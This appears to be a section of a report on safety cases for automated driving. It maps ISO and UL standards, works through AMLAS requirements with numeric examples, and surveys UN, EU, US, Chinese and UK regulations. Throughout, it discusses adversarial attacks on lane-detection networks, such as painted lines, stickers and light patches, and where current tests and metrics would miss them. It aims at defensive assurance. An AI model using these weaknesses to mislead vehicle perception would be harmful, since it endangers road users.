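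A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. In this example, the real camera's automatic exposure might make fresh paint look brighter than it does in the simulator. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called Assurance 2.0, in which developers look for defeaters and must either answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They also write down side claims, which help justify a step in the reasoning; one here would be that the simulated camera responds to paint as the real one does.

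*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) recommends separating the risk argument, which explains how the design controls each hazard, from the confidence argument, which gives the reasons to believe the risk argument. For example, if a false line makes the car leave its lane in a test, there is a problem with the risk argument. Even if every test goes well, there is a problem with the confidence argument if the testers used last year's network.

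### Five standards and one painted line

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a software bug. According to Werling and colleagues, the standard assumes that the intended behaviour is safe and covers only deviations from it. In their example, a car that hits a pothole at full speed is not malfunctioning if its specification doesn't require it to slow down for a bad surface. By the same logic, a car that follows a false painted line is working as intended if its specification requires it to follow detected lane lines.

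ISO 21448 fills part of this gap. It covers hazards that arise without any fault, because the specification is incomplete or the perception system isn't good enough. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The aim is to reduce the risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios. A straight repair seam that looks like a lane line clearly falls within the standard's scope.

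A deliberately painted line may fall outside the scope of ISO 21448. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) reports that the standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but "explicitly excludes antagonistic attacks". The paper relied on a draft, so a manufacturer would have to check the wording of the final 2022 edition.

ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering for a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers identify what needs protection, work out how someone could attack it, and rate the possible harm and the difficulty of the attack. Altering images on the camera cable fits this process well. Painting a misleading line on the road fits less obviously, because the attacker never touches the car's electronics and every message inside the car is genuine. A security team that focuses on networks and software access could easily leave this attack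 out.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to a vehicle's AI elements. Its safety analysis focuses on insufficiencies, and it leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards. UL 4600 sets criteria for judging an autonomous product's safety case but, as Loba and colleagues point out, does not provide a process or requirements for constructing the argument.

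The table applies these descriptions to two lines that look identical on the road. The last two columns are interpretations, not quotations from the standards.

| Standard | Subject | Line left by accident | Line painted to mislead cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hardware and software faults | Outside, unless a fault causes the error | Outside, unless a fault causes the error |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault | Inside | Outside, as Borg and colleagues read the draft |
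| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI elements | Inside | Unclear |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity | Outside | Inside, if the team treats the road scene as a route of attack |
| UL 4600 | Judging safety cases | The safety case should address it | The safety case should address it |

The network's tendency to follow the painted line is a performance weakness, and deliberately exploiting that weakness is a security threat. The problem may go unaddressed if the performance and security teams each assume the other is handling it.

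*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives a more useful test, which includes a security requirement among a machine-learning component's safety requirements if it influences how safety-critical the component's output is. A requirement to withstand false lane lines meets this test, whether or not an attacker painted them.

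Another solution is to cover safety and security in one case. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (*TIGARS*, 2020), a set of technical notes, does this by widening the safety case into an assurance case, and considers testing in both harmless and hostile environments. Security engineers have their own version of the safety case, called a security assurance case. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024), a licentiate (pre-doctoral) thesis, includes an approach that starts from assets, the things that need protection. For lane centring, the correctness of the lane estimate could be one of those assets.

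### From a road hazard to a number for the network

Developers often use machine learning for perception because perception is hard to specify, according to *The missing link* (2021). A safety case still needs testable requirements. AMLAS addresses this problem in six stages: setting the scope, writing requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it in the vehicle. Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for that part. If verification fails, the developers may have to change the data, the model or even the requirements.

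#### Stop signs

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for BSI, the British standards body, Hawkins (2025) works through the example of a network that detects traffic signs. The same steps would apply to detecting lane lines.

The engineers start with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. They use this number, the vehicle's braking performance and the number of frames in which the camera sees each sign to derive requirements for the component. It must detect stop signs within 80 m in 95% of frames, place them within 1.2 m of their true position, and have a probability above 99% of avoiding false detections in each frame. The engineers then translate these three requirements into one score for the network, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

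The network must reach that score in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. These conditions determine what the training data must contain. In the example, the images come from German roads and a different camera, so the engineers remove signs that don't exist in the UK and argue that the two cameras are comparable. People who did not develop the network then create the verification data. They increase simulated haze until the network fails, and find that it keeps the required score up to a haze level of 0.5.

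That last test would adapt well to attacks. Engineers could increase the length or contrast of a false line until the car left its lane, to find a limit in physical units. The example includes no attacks. "Damage" and "obscuration" come closest, but a randomly damaged sign is a much weaker test than a sticker chosen to fool the network.

The 95% target also has a weakness against attacks, because a network could meet it by detecting 19 of every 20 signs perfectly and missing the twentieth in every frame. An attack on one particular sign would cause this pattern of misses, though random errors rarely would.

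#### Pedestrians

SMIRK, the system described by Borg and colleagues, brakes automatically for pedestrians in a simulator. They chose very easy conditions, with a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian. Applying AMLAS still required 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

The researchers set limits on both missed pedestrians and false braking because both are hazards. Missing a pedestrian can be fatal, although the driver can still brake. If the system brakes for something that isn't a pedestrian, the driver has almost no chance to intervene. The limits include a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 m.

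The requirements also limit how misses may cluster. In 99% of sequences of five frames, the network may miss a pedestrian in at most one frame. If misses were independent, a 7% miss rate would produce two or more misses in about 4% of sequences, so this rule is considerably stricter than a limit on the average miss rate. A similar rule for lanes would limit the number of consecutive frames in which the path points the wrong way. Such a rule would still not be enough against attacks, because the 1% of sequences allowed to break it could all occur at one place.

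SMIRK includes a "safety cage", which reduces false braking by rejecting images that differ too much from the training data. But the car doesn't brake when the cage rejects an image, so an attacker could try to make a real pedestrian look unfamiliar enough to be rejected. Borg and colleagues did not examine this possibility because they left security out of their safety case.

#### Where do the targets come from?

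Werling and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already broken down the whole vehicle's acceptable risk into testable targets for the AI component. They argue that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 don't explain how to do this for a Level 3 system.

The examples support the criticism. The BSI document moves from missed signs per 1,000 miles to 95% of frames without showing the calculation. SMIRK's target of 93% accuracy comes from an illustration in AMLAS, although the team then checked that it worked for their system. AMLAS states that it takes acceptable risk targets as an input and assumes that the safety requirements given to the component are correct. The three documents are also not independent, since Hawkins wrote the BSI example and led the work on AMLAS, which SMIRK follows.

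At Level 2, the missing step matters less because a driver can correct many errors. In an example by Werling and colleagues, a steering limiter prevents violent swerves, and the remaining target is one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours, which a manufacturer can check on the road. A manufacturer of a Level 3 car has to calculate how each component's errors contribute to the risk of a crash.

### An argument for a lane and drivable-area network

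In an invented example, a Level 3 system drives on motorways at up to 60 km/h. One network finds the lane lines and the drivable area. The main hazard is that the car leaves its lane or the road while nobody is watching.

As in the earlier examples, a centred car has 0.9 m to spare on each side. Suppose normal steering and measurement errors can use up 0.4 m, which leaves 0.5 m for an attack. At 60 km/h, a heading error of 2 degrees moves the car sideways at 0.58 m/s. If the system takes 0.5 seconds to detect the error and 0.2 seconds to switch to a fallback, the car drifts 0.41 m in that time. Stopping the sideways motion at 3 m/s² adds 0.06 m, for a total of 0.47 m, so the car just stays within its lane.

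This gives the first perception requirement, that a heading error of 2 degrees must not go undetected for more than half a second. The same calculation for 4 degrees leaves less than 0.04 seconds for detection, which is shorter than one frame at 20 frames per second. The design therefore also needs a steering limit that prevents the error from growing that quickly.

A second requirement could be that the network never marks the drivable area as extending more than 0.2 m beyond the real road edge within the 46 m the car needs to stop. With the example camera used earlier, 0.2 m at 46 m is only about 4 pixels wide. A third would limit how long the network may mark clear road as blocked.

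The table turns this into an outline of an argument. A real safety case would divide each row into many smaller claims.

| Step | Claim | Evidence needed | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle hazard | The car stays in its lane and on the road | Hazard analysis and closed-loop tests | The analysis leaves out unnecessary stops |
| Perception requirement | The error limits above keep the car safe | Calculations checked on a real vehicle | The car steers or brakes less well on a wet road |
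| Threat model | The tests cover marks, shadows and light from an attacker who knows the network | Published attacks and a review by the security team | The attacker also falsifies the car's position on the map |
| Test evidence | The network meets its limits under the strongest attacks found | Adaptive attacks on the final software, with errors measured in metres | Nobody tested a stronger adaptive attack, or engineers quantised the network after testing |
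| Defence | Another source reveals the errors that remain | Tests that attack both sources at once | Both sources depend on the same camera |
| Monitoring | The manufacturer notices new attacks and corrects the weakness | Stored images, reports grouped by location, and tests after each update | The attack triggers no alarm |

#### Answering the defeaters

An untested adaptive attack is the hardest defeater to answer. At one setting, the lane verifier described earlier missed about three times as many pixel attacks after researchers adapted them to it, so a safety case that reported only the ordinary attacks would have badly understated the miss rate. An independent team with the source code, several attack methods and ample computing time can strengthen the evidence, but it cannot prove that no better attack exists. The safety case should therefore state how hard the team searched and list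 the remaining doubt as a risk.

Quantisation, the conversion to lower-precision arithmetic, is easier to deal with. AMLAS requires evidence that the test platform sufficiently represents the one in the vehicle, but does not elaborate. The manufacturer can repeat the attacks on the converted network, which resolves the defeater until the next software update.

An attack on one camera can invalidate several pieces of evidence at once. Suppose a safety case relies on the lane lines, the drivable area, a map that the car builds while driving, and a lane-departure warning. All four may come from the same camera. Engineers therefore need to trace every check back to its sensor and software. If two checks share either one, they can't be counted as independent in the safety case.

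A different sensor helps only if the same attack doesn't fool it too. The side claim "the lidar can reveal a false line" could hold for a strip of sunlight but not for a white sticker, so the safety case would need to specify which attacks the claim covers.

#### When to write the argument

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, recommend developing the safety argument together with the system and maintaining it after release. They warn against writing it at the end from whatever documents exist. A team that did so after measuring mIoU under PGD might build its argument around that score, even though the score is weak evidence of where the car would go.

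Starting the safety case early also makes it easier to act on a defeater. If engineers discover during design that every check depends on one camera, they can add another sensor. After production begins, they may only be able to lower the maximum speed. Maintaining the safety case matters particularly for attacks, because a newly published method can weaken its argument without any change to the car.

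### Why 3,000 successful tests say little about an attacker

Suppose a car completes 3,000 random trials without a failure. If the true failure probability is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

The manufacturer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, but only if the trials are a random sample of the conditions in which the car will drive.

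An attacker searches for patterns that cause failures instead of choosing them at random. Suppose one in every 10,000 possible patterns makes the car leave its lane. Then 3,000 random tests have a 74% chance of missing all of them. An attacker who tries 30,000 patterns in simulation has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and can then put it on a road where many cars will encounter it. The 0.1% limit on the failure rate holds for random patterns, but not for a road where an attacker has chosen the pattern.

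A fleet-wide average can hide an attack at one location. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, the target of one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours allows 100 failures a day. A patch on one bend that affects 30% of the 200 equipped cars passing it daily would cause 60 failures a day. The fleet could still meet its target if ordinary failures stayed below 40 a day, even though that bend had become extremely dangerous. Monitoring should therefore group failures by place as well as count them.

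Attacks also undermine a common way to reduce testing. In the three-sensor example by Werling and colleagues, data from 1,000 encounters with pedestrians supports the same estimate as about 100,000 successful stops by the complete vehicle. This hundredfold reduction disappears if an attacker can disturb two sensors together.

In principle, the risk from one kind of attack is

P(someone attacks) × P(the attack works) × expected harm if it works.

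Tests can estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, but only for the attacks that engineers have tried. The likelihood that someone will attempt an attack depends on people's motives and opportunities, and it can rise suddenly after someone publishes a working pattern. A low number of past incidents is therefore weak evidence about next year. Assuming that an attack is certain doesn't solve the problem, because no car could be safe against every possible act of sabotage.

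### Three ways to argue without an attack probability

#### Rating how difficult an attack is

Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate how feasible an attack is rather than assigning it a numerical probability. They can base the rating on the time, expertise, product knowledge, opportunity and equipment the attack requires. They then combine the rating with the possible harm to decide which risks to treat first.

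The road attacks described earlier would receive quite different ratings. The Dirty Road Patch requires full knowledge of the network and access to a long stretch of road. The sunlight canopy is cheap and requires neither, so it deserves attention first, although it works only at certain times of day.

A rating of an attack's difficulty can quickly become outdated. Researchers had to reverse-engineer a Tesla to find stickers that fooled it, but anyone copying the attack would have needed only the stickers and their positions. Engineers should therefore rate the effort of repeating an attack as well as the effort of inventing it. A rating of "difficult" is a good reason to test another attack first, but it is weak evidence that the car is safe, because one skilled and determined person may be able to carry out the attack.

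#### Proving that small changes have no effect

Certified robustness also avoids the need to estimate the probability of an attack, because the guarantee holds within its limit however often someone attacks. It is the strongest kind of evidence available for a claim about the network, but the limit has to correspond to realistic attacks on the road.

Hawkins and colleagues make this point about image networks. If a network tolerates pixel changes below 0.06 for a single image, we still know little about how it will perform in rain. They argue that such a limit is useful only after someone translates it into a quantity such as a steering angle. The smoothing guarantee described earlier fails this test for lane marks, since even a barely visible sticker exceeds its limit.

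A guarantee against patches of a certain size is easier to use in a safety case because an engineer can measure a patch on the road. A claim such as "no patch smaller than one square metre can change the lane mask undetected" would fit into the argument above. A larger patch is a defeater for that argument, so the manufacturer would need other evidence for all patches above the limit.

#### Limiting what a wrong output can do

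In system-level mitigation, developers assume that an attack on the network will succeed, and the safety case has to show that the car will still stay in its lane or stop safely. AMLAS allows developers to relax the requirements on a network if other components, not based on machine learning, provide redundancy. For attacks, this is justified only if the redundant components keep working under the same attack.

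In the openpilot simulations described earlier, emergency braking that used independent data prevented every accident caused by a false distance but fewer than half of those caused by a false path curvature. A manufacturer could therefore use that result to support a claim about rear-end collisions, but a claim about lane departures would need a separate source of lane information.

The safety case should rely mainly on this approach, because it can limit the harm from attacks that nobody has thought of. Feasibility ratings are better suited to deciding which attacks to test, and guarantees can support narrow claims about the network. Even with this approach, an attacker can set off a false alarm to make the car stop, so the safety case must also show that stopping is safe where that happens, for example in a tunnel or just beyond a bend.

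The manufacturer must also decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. AMLAS suggests comparison with an existing system as one way to decide, and a human driver is the obvious choice. People already accept that vandals could confuse an attentive driver by removing signs or painting misleading lines. A car that follows a faint strip of light most drivers would ignore would be harder to justify, especially if every car with the same software made the same mistake.

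## What do vehicle regulations require?

In the European Union, Japan and many other countries, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Under this system, known as type approval, a manufacturer does not decide alone whether its safety case is good enough. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. The rules require a safety case, but the summaries from regulators and law firms mention no required test against adversarial camera images.

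### One set of rules under two agreements

WP.29 voted twice on the same requirements because its members belong to two agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under the 1958 Agreement, whose members include the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under the 1998 Agreement, which also includes the United States, China and Canada.

Under the 1958 Agreement, a car approved in one country can be sold in the other participating countries without further checks, according to an AFP report in The Korea Herald. If one authority overlooks a vulnerability to false lane lines, cars with that vulnerability could reach many countries. The 1998 Agreement does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

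Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives "roughly one month" after the vote, while an official of the working party behind the rules told AFP he expected January 2027.

January is the correct date for Regulation No. 185. Under a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the parties have six months to object, and the regulation will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them do. The one-month figure may refer to the wait for this notice, which came five weeks after the vote.

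Regulation No. 26 follows a different process, in which the vote itself establishes the regulation, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Each country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of it, or tells WP.29 why it cannot. The regulation therefore already exists, but it binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into national law.

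### What the manufacturer has to show

The new rules cover systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain (Level 3 and above). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, reports that these systems must not cause a collision and must detect and respond to relevant objects and events. The draft sets no numerical performance limits. For example, it gives no maximum error for a lane line, so the manufacturer has to choose and justify one.

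According to WP.29's March 2026 session report, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

Auditors check the safety management system, which is the company's set of procedures for controlling risk from development through use on the road. A sensible procedure would make a named team responsible for reading new attack research and repeating the relevant tests, although the summaries don't mention this.

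The safety case must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers choose how to make that comparison. The choice matters for attacks because a fleet-wide average can hide the danger at a single bend, which a comparison with a human driver on that bend would reveal.

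#### Credible tests

Manufacturers must combine simulation with tests on tracks and public roads, and show that their simulations are credible. A simulator can be credible for ordinary traffic but not for attacks. For instance, the glowing patches that Wong and colleagues used may look different from printed ones on a real road. A manufacturer that tests false markings in simulation should therefore compare some of the results with those from tests using real markings and a real camera.

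The authority can also run its own confirmatory tests. A proposal from the European Commission, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would allow these tests to be virtual and to take place inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. An authority could therefore put a false lane line in front of the car, but the proposal does not require this.

Another Commission proposal suggests judging test coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills tested, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. A manufacturer could cover all four well using only accidental sources of error, such as worn paint and railing shadows, and never test a pattern optimised to fool its network.

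#### Monitoring and recorded images

Manufacturers must monitor their cars after sale and report significant safety events. According to a document from two industry associations, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, some reporting thresholds depend on whether the car's event data recorder was triggered. These recorders mainly capture crashes. If a car briefly followed a false line and returned to its lane without hitting anything, the event might therefore not meet those thresholds, even though it would be an early warning of an attack.

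The car must also store safety-related data. A May 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) specified camera images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it, and the working party adopted a later revision of that proposal. At 60 km/h, a car travels 117 m in 7 seconds, so the images could show an entire 36 m road patch. They might not reveal an attack on the camera's data connection if the recorder saved the images before the attacker changed them.

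### Where would an attack fit?

The cybersecurity requirements seem the most likely to cover adversarial attacks. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), another law firm's summary, says that systems must include cybersecurity and software-update capabilities. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article from a vehicle security company, links the cybersecurity provisions to UN Regulation No. 155, discussed below.

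Draft reporting guidance suggests a fairly narrow view of cybersecurity. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would require manufacturers to report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of the car's small computers. The previous wording covered only units that an attacker had already compromised. The change would cover more attacks on the car's electronics, including failed attempts, but a misleading line painted on the road might still go unreported because it compromises no computer.

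The rules on foreseeable misuse probably don't help either, because someone who lays stickers on the road is not using the car. The example in Inside Global Tech is a system that disables the manual controls while it is driving, which protects against mistakes by the person in the car.

The scenario audit provides a stronger argument. According to Inside Global Tech, regulators will check that the manufacturer's analysis covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. Jing and colleagues published their Tesla sticker attack in 2021, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that misleading road marks were unforeseeable. This would justify testing some false lines, but not necessarily searching for the most harmful one.

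The adopted text and its annexes may address the problem in passages the summaries omit, so manufacturers need to check them directly. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adopting the official guidance, over a month after Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect. The guidance will explain the existing requirements without adding new ones.

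New requirements would need an amendment. The working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group's published list of future topics includes connectivity, data storage and safety-case requirements, but not adversarial attacks. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a separate UN group on artificial intelligence plans to submit a reference document to WP.29 in June 2027.

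### Older rules for lane keeping and security

The new UN rules exclude driver assistance, so they don't cover most of the systems in the published lane attacks, including the Tesla that followed stickers and the cars running openpilot. The results are still relevant to Level 3 cars, because these may use similar lane detectors.

#### Regulation No. 171: driver assistance

UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. According to the regulation's introduction on EUR-Lex, drivers must permanently monitor both the surroundings and the system. Manufacturers must show their safety management system to the approval authority every three years and report on the system's operation every year until production ends, according to a document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

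This approach relies on the driver to correct errors such as a false lane. The simulator study by Paula and colleagues gives reason to doubt that drivers can do so in time. A manufacturer could run a similar study with a false line and use the result as evidence, whether or not the regulation requires it.

Regulation No. 171 applies to the vehicle as its manufacturer submits it for approval. Owners install openpilot afterwards, so the approval authority would probably never examine how the car behaves with it.

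#### Regulation No. 157: automated lane keeping

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, where the system does the driving. Inside Global Tech misleadingly lists it among the rules for driver assistance. The first version, from 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h on suitable roads.

The regulation includes track tests of whether the car stays in its lane on different curves, behind a vehicle that swerves within the lane, and with another vehicle close beside it. None of these tests includes a false lane line. For protection against cyberattacks, the regulation refers manufacturers to Regulation No. 155.

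#### Regulation No. 155: cybersecurity

UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, and test their security measures before approval. The consolidated text in the Official Journal of the European Union (*UN Regulation No. 155*, 2025) includes amendments up to Supplement 3. A Council of the EU list of regulations that may be amended in June 2026 includes Nos. 157 and 171 but not No. 155.

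Regulation No. 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components. Like the definition in ISO/SAE 21434, this clearly covers altered images on the camera cable but fits a false lane line painted on the road less well. However, the regulation's list of threats includes false satellite-navigation messages, which also mislead a car from outside without breaking into its computer. A security team could cite this similarity to justify including false lane lines in its risk assessment, but an approval authority might not accept it.

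### National and EU rules

**European Union.** *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026, sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles. According to its introduction on EUR-Lex, authorities assess whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant traffic scenarios and risks, and whether its simulation results are valid. The EU's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, does not apply most of its high-risk requirements directly to AI in type-approved vehicles. Instead, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. These requirements include measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to make a model err. Carmakers have to take such measures under the Act only if the Commission adds them to vehicle law.

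**United States.** As of March 2026, the United States had no federal safety regulation specifically for automated driving systems, according to Sidley. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, which fits poorly with a flexible safety case. Sidley therefore considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its rules. In a notice, NHTSA describes incident reporting requirements for both automated driving and Level 2 driver assistance systems, and asks to continue them in a reduced form. These reports could reveal several crashes at the same false marking, but only after the harm has occurred.

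Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry is preparing mandatory standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. The standards will build on the UN rules, add more detailed technical requirements, and strengthen user training to prevent misuse. These requirements could include tests with misleading road markings, but the announcement does not mention any.

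**United Kingdom.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, called an authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. The government must write safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to later regulations and does not itself prescribe tests against adversarial images. The United Kingdom belongs to the 1958 Agreement and supported the new UN rules.

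### Required, permitted or not mentioned?

The table shows whether each rule is known to require a test against adversarial camera inputs and whether a manufacturer could use such a test as evidence. The last column is an interpretation based on how each rule works.

| Rule | Test required? | Usable as evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | None mentioned in the summaries | Yes, in the safety case |
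| UN Regulation No. 155 | Security tests required, but no specific camera attack | Yes for altered camera data, less clearly for marks on the road |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Not among the lane-keeping track tests | Probably, in the wider safety assessment |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | None known | Probably, especially with real drivers |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | None mentioned in its introduction | Yes, as one of the manufacturer's scenarios |
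| EU AI Act | No specific test, but it names adversarial examples | Only through vehicle rules |
| US federal rules | No federal automated-driving rule as of March 2026 | No approval process in which to submit it |
| China's planned standards | None announced | Depends on the final text |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | None in the Act itself | Probably, to show that the car meets the safety principles |

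Manufacturers may submit adversarial tests, but this permission gives them little reason to run any. If they find a successful attack, they have to fix the weakness or explain the remaining risk, which they may avoid by not looking. An authority could change this by asking every manufacturer how thoroughly it searched for attacks on the final software and what the car did under the worst one it found.
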